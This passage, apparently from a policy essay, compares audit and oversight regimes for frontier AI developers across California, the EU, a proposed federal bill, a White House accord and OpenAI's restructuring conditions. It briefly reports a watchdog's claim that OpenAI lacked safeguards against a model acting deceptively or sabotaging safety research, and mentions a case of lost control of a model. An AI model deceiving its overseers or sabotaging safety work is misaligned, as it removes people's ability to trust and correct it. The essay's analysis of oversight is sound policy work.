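An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the final law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

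AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, after which auditors must register before selling or conducting covered audits. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. In place of these periods, the enacted version has only a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. The fixed periods would have been easier to enforce in a field where people often move between assessors and developers.

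A policy analyst told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for later audit requirements. That seems right, and the order makes sense, because a state that required audits before it had standards for auditors would mostly get bad audits.

### The European Union's inspectors

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate general-purpose models, but it does not require an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for these models with fines. It can demand documents and, if they don't show whether a company has complied, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly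 after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

This arrangement keeps the company from choosing its own examiner. The AI Office also doesn't have to accept the company's framework as the standard, because the act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If they don't, the Commission can order them to make changes, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

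The AI Office's power to inspect models does not guarantee inspections, because its staff is limited and it must choose which models to examine. Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit every year. The European rules may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, and one such model caused most of the damage in July. An annual audit would help a European regulator decide what to inspect.

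### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July, they introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill has two levels of outside review.

The lower level closely follows Illinois's rules and would require a yearly audit of whether a company obeyed its own framework. It would apply to any frontier developer that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so it would cover the rich start-up that Illinois's rules leave out. The auditor could question staff and examine systems as well as documents.

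The upper level applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the department and the company at the same moment, so that the company can't tone it down first.
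2. The company has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Under the bill, officials could read the unredacted report and overrule excessive redactions in the public version. Losing control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

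The bill defines safeguards as "adequate" if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely about a model that might both speed up drug research and help someone make a pathogen. The bill would still require someone outside the company to make that judgement and sign it.

The federal bill may never become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. State officials also have reason to be wary, because the June draft would have restricted state regulation for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A federal law with licensed verifiers would be worth that restriction. But if negotiators removed the verifiers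 and kept the limits on states, the public would have less protection than Illinois already provides.

### Promises to the White House and to two attorneys general

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police", according to the Associated Press.

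No company can be fined for breaking the accord. The accord could still have some effect, because a company that falsely tells customers it has an independent auditor may be deceiving them, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. But a company can choose an undemanding auditor, have it examine only a narrow question, and still truthfully say it has an auditor.

OpenAI made more specific promises when it restructured in October 2025. Because it began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have sued to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it in exchange for conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission,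 not shareholders' interests.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's framework would allow it. That is more power than Illinois gives its attorney general. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can't sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings and see its papers.

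However, the committee is made up of OpenAI directors, so it is not an outside auditor. It doesn't have to publish its findings. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, saying that its proceedings were confidential. No one has publicly answered Senator Blumenthal's questions about the committee's part in the Hugging Face affair. The attorneys general could ask, and they are better placed than a senator to insist on a reply.

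### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Binding force | Access | Independence of the auditor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law. Audits from 2028. | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | Company picks and pays. No financial interest, and no fee tied to results. | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | No auditor. The state receives reports and summaries. | Not applicable | Up to $1 million per violation |
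| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law for auditors. Developers need not hire one. | Whatever the contract provides | State criteria, and a registry from 2029 | Loss of designation or registration |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | No auditor. The state receives reports. | Not applicable | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Law. Fines possible since August 2026. | Documents, the model and source code, on demand | The regulator, or experts it appoints | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
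| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Records, staff and systems | Company picks. The government licenses verifiers for the largest developers. | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency suspension |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whatever the company allows | Company picks | None |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Commitments to two attorneys general | The nonprofit's safety committee oversees the company | No outside auditor. The committee's chair may not join the company's board. | No fixed fine. The attorneys general could go to court. |

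### What a violation could cost

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent would allow a fine of $600 million. SB 53 would allow a fine of $1 million for one violation, or 0.005 per cent of turnover.

California would have to prove 600 separate violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to reach the European figure. Illinois or New York would have to prove 201, because their penalties rise after the first violation. Under the federal bill, a single violation would have to continue for 600 days.

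These are maximums, and the actual penalties would probably be much lower. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so California might argue that each misleading document or missed report is a separate violation. If it proved 20, the maximum would be $20 million, or 0.1 per cent of turnover.

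An executive deciding whether to delay a release by a month, at a cost of hundreds of millions in sales, could therefore ignore the state penalties on financial grounds. The state laws depend on companies caring about the embarrassment of a public violation. Many do, but the state needs penalties to deter the ones that don't.

### Auditing a company against its own rules

The state laws require developers to keep commitments that the developers write themselves and can change. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

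Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had hoped that its earlier policy would encourage similar commitments from governments and the rest of the industry, but most of these had not come. It also said that some safeguards it had promised for very capable models, such as security against the most determined state-backed hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

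Anthropic's policy change creates a difficulty for auditors. If the company had kept training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, an auditor applying the old policy would have reported a serious breach. An auditor applying the new policy to the same conduct a month later might have found full compliance. SB 315 would require the company to publish the change and its justification within 30 days, but wouldn't prevent it from weakening a rule.

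Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53. A state audit might cover only that document and leave out promises in the better-known policy.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the Midas Project claimed that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

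OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that ability, citing proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's reading may be what its drafters intended. But the company wrote the rule, decided what it meant, and ran the tests that showed it didn't apply. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's staff had read the clause that way before the release or only after someone complained. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the claim.

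The episode also gave every developer a reason to write a vague framework, because a developer is less likely to violate a promise to take "appropriate" measures than a precise one. Audits could strengthen that incentive, because the company with the most demanding framework has the most ways to fail. States could counter it by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, as the federal bill would have the Commerce Department do, or by having auditors say publicly when a framework is too vague to test.

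### Objections to mandatory audits

Cost is the weakest objection for the companies these laws cover. There is no good public estimate of what a full frontier audit would cost, but even $10 million would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year. For a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold, it would be 2 per cent, which is a significant burden. Duplicate audits would also be a nuisance. SB 315 partly addresses this by letting the state accept compliance with a federal law instead, if that law requires equivalent audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to avoid making companies repeat similar work.

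Developers have better reason to fear leaks. Each auditor is another person who could be bribed, hacked or careless, and METR has already had an access key stolen. Having auditors examine sensitive records on the company's premises and computers makes leaks much less likely. Banning notes reduces the risk further but begins to undermine the audit, because auditors need working papers to support their conclusions. A better rule would let them keep full notes on a secure machine that stays in the building.

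People on both sides worry about the shortage of qualified auditors. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. A supporter answered that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts. Both were right, but financial auditors check figures against accounting rules that took generations to develop, while frontier AI safety has hardly any of the "generally accepted auditing standards" that SB 315 refers to. Large accounting firms could meet the act's test by hiring a few specialists, and might then report only on whether the company had completed its paperwork.

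Waiting for the auditing profession to mature before requiring audits wouldn't help much, because few people will train for work that no company has to buy. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare. The federal bill's requirement would begin to apply to the largest developers only a year after the first licensed verifier could take a client, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers. Only a handful of companies would need an audit at first, so few experts would be required.

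Capture is the hardest problem, because the Illinois auditor depends on the company it audits to hire it again next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of what this dependence does. It reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-measure some of the results. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants then polluted less.

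A safety framework is harder to re-measure than a chimney's emissions, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But Illinois could copy most of the design. It will already charge developers a share of the cost of administering SB 315, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The federal bill would instead revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards, but it would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, even if they had been careless. Some protection is probably necessary, since no insurer would cover a small nonprofit against a billion-dollar disaster. However, licensing officials would have to catch a lenient verifier before a disaster, because injured parties could almost never sue it afterwards.
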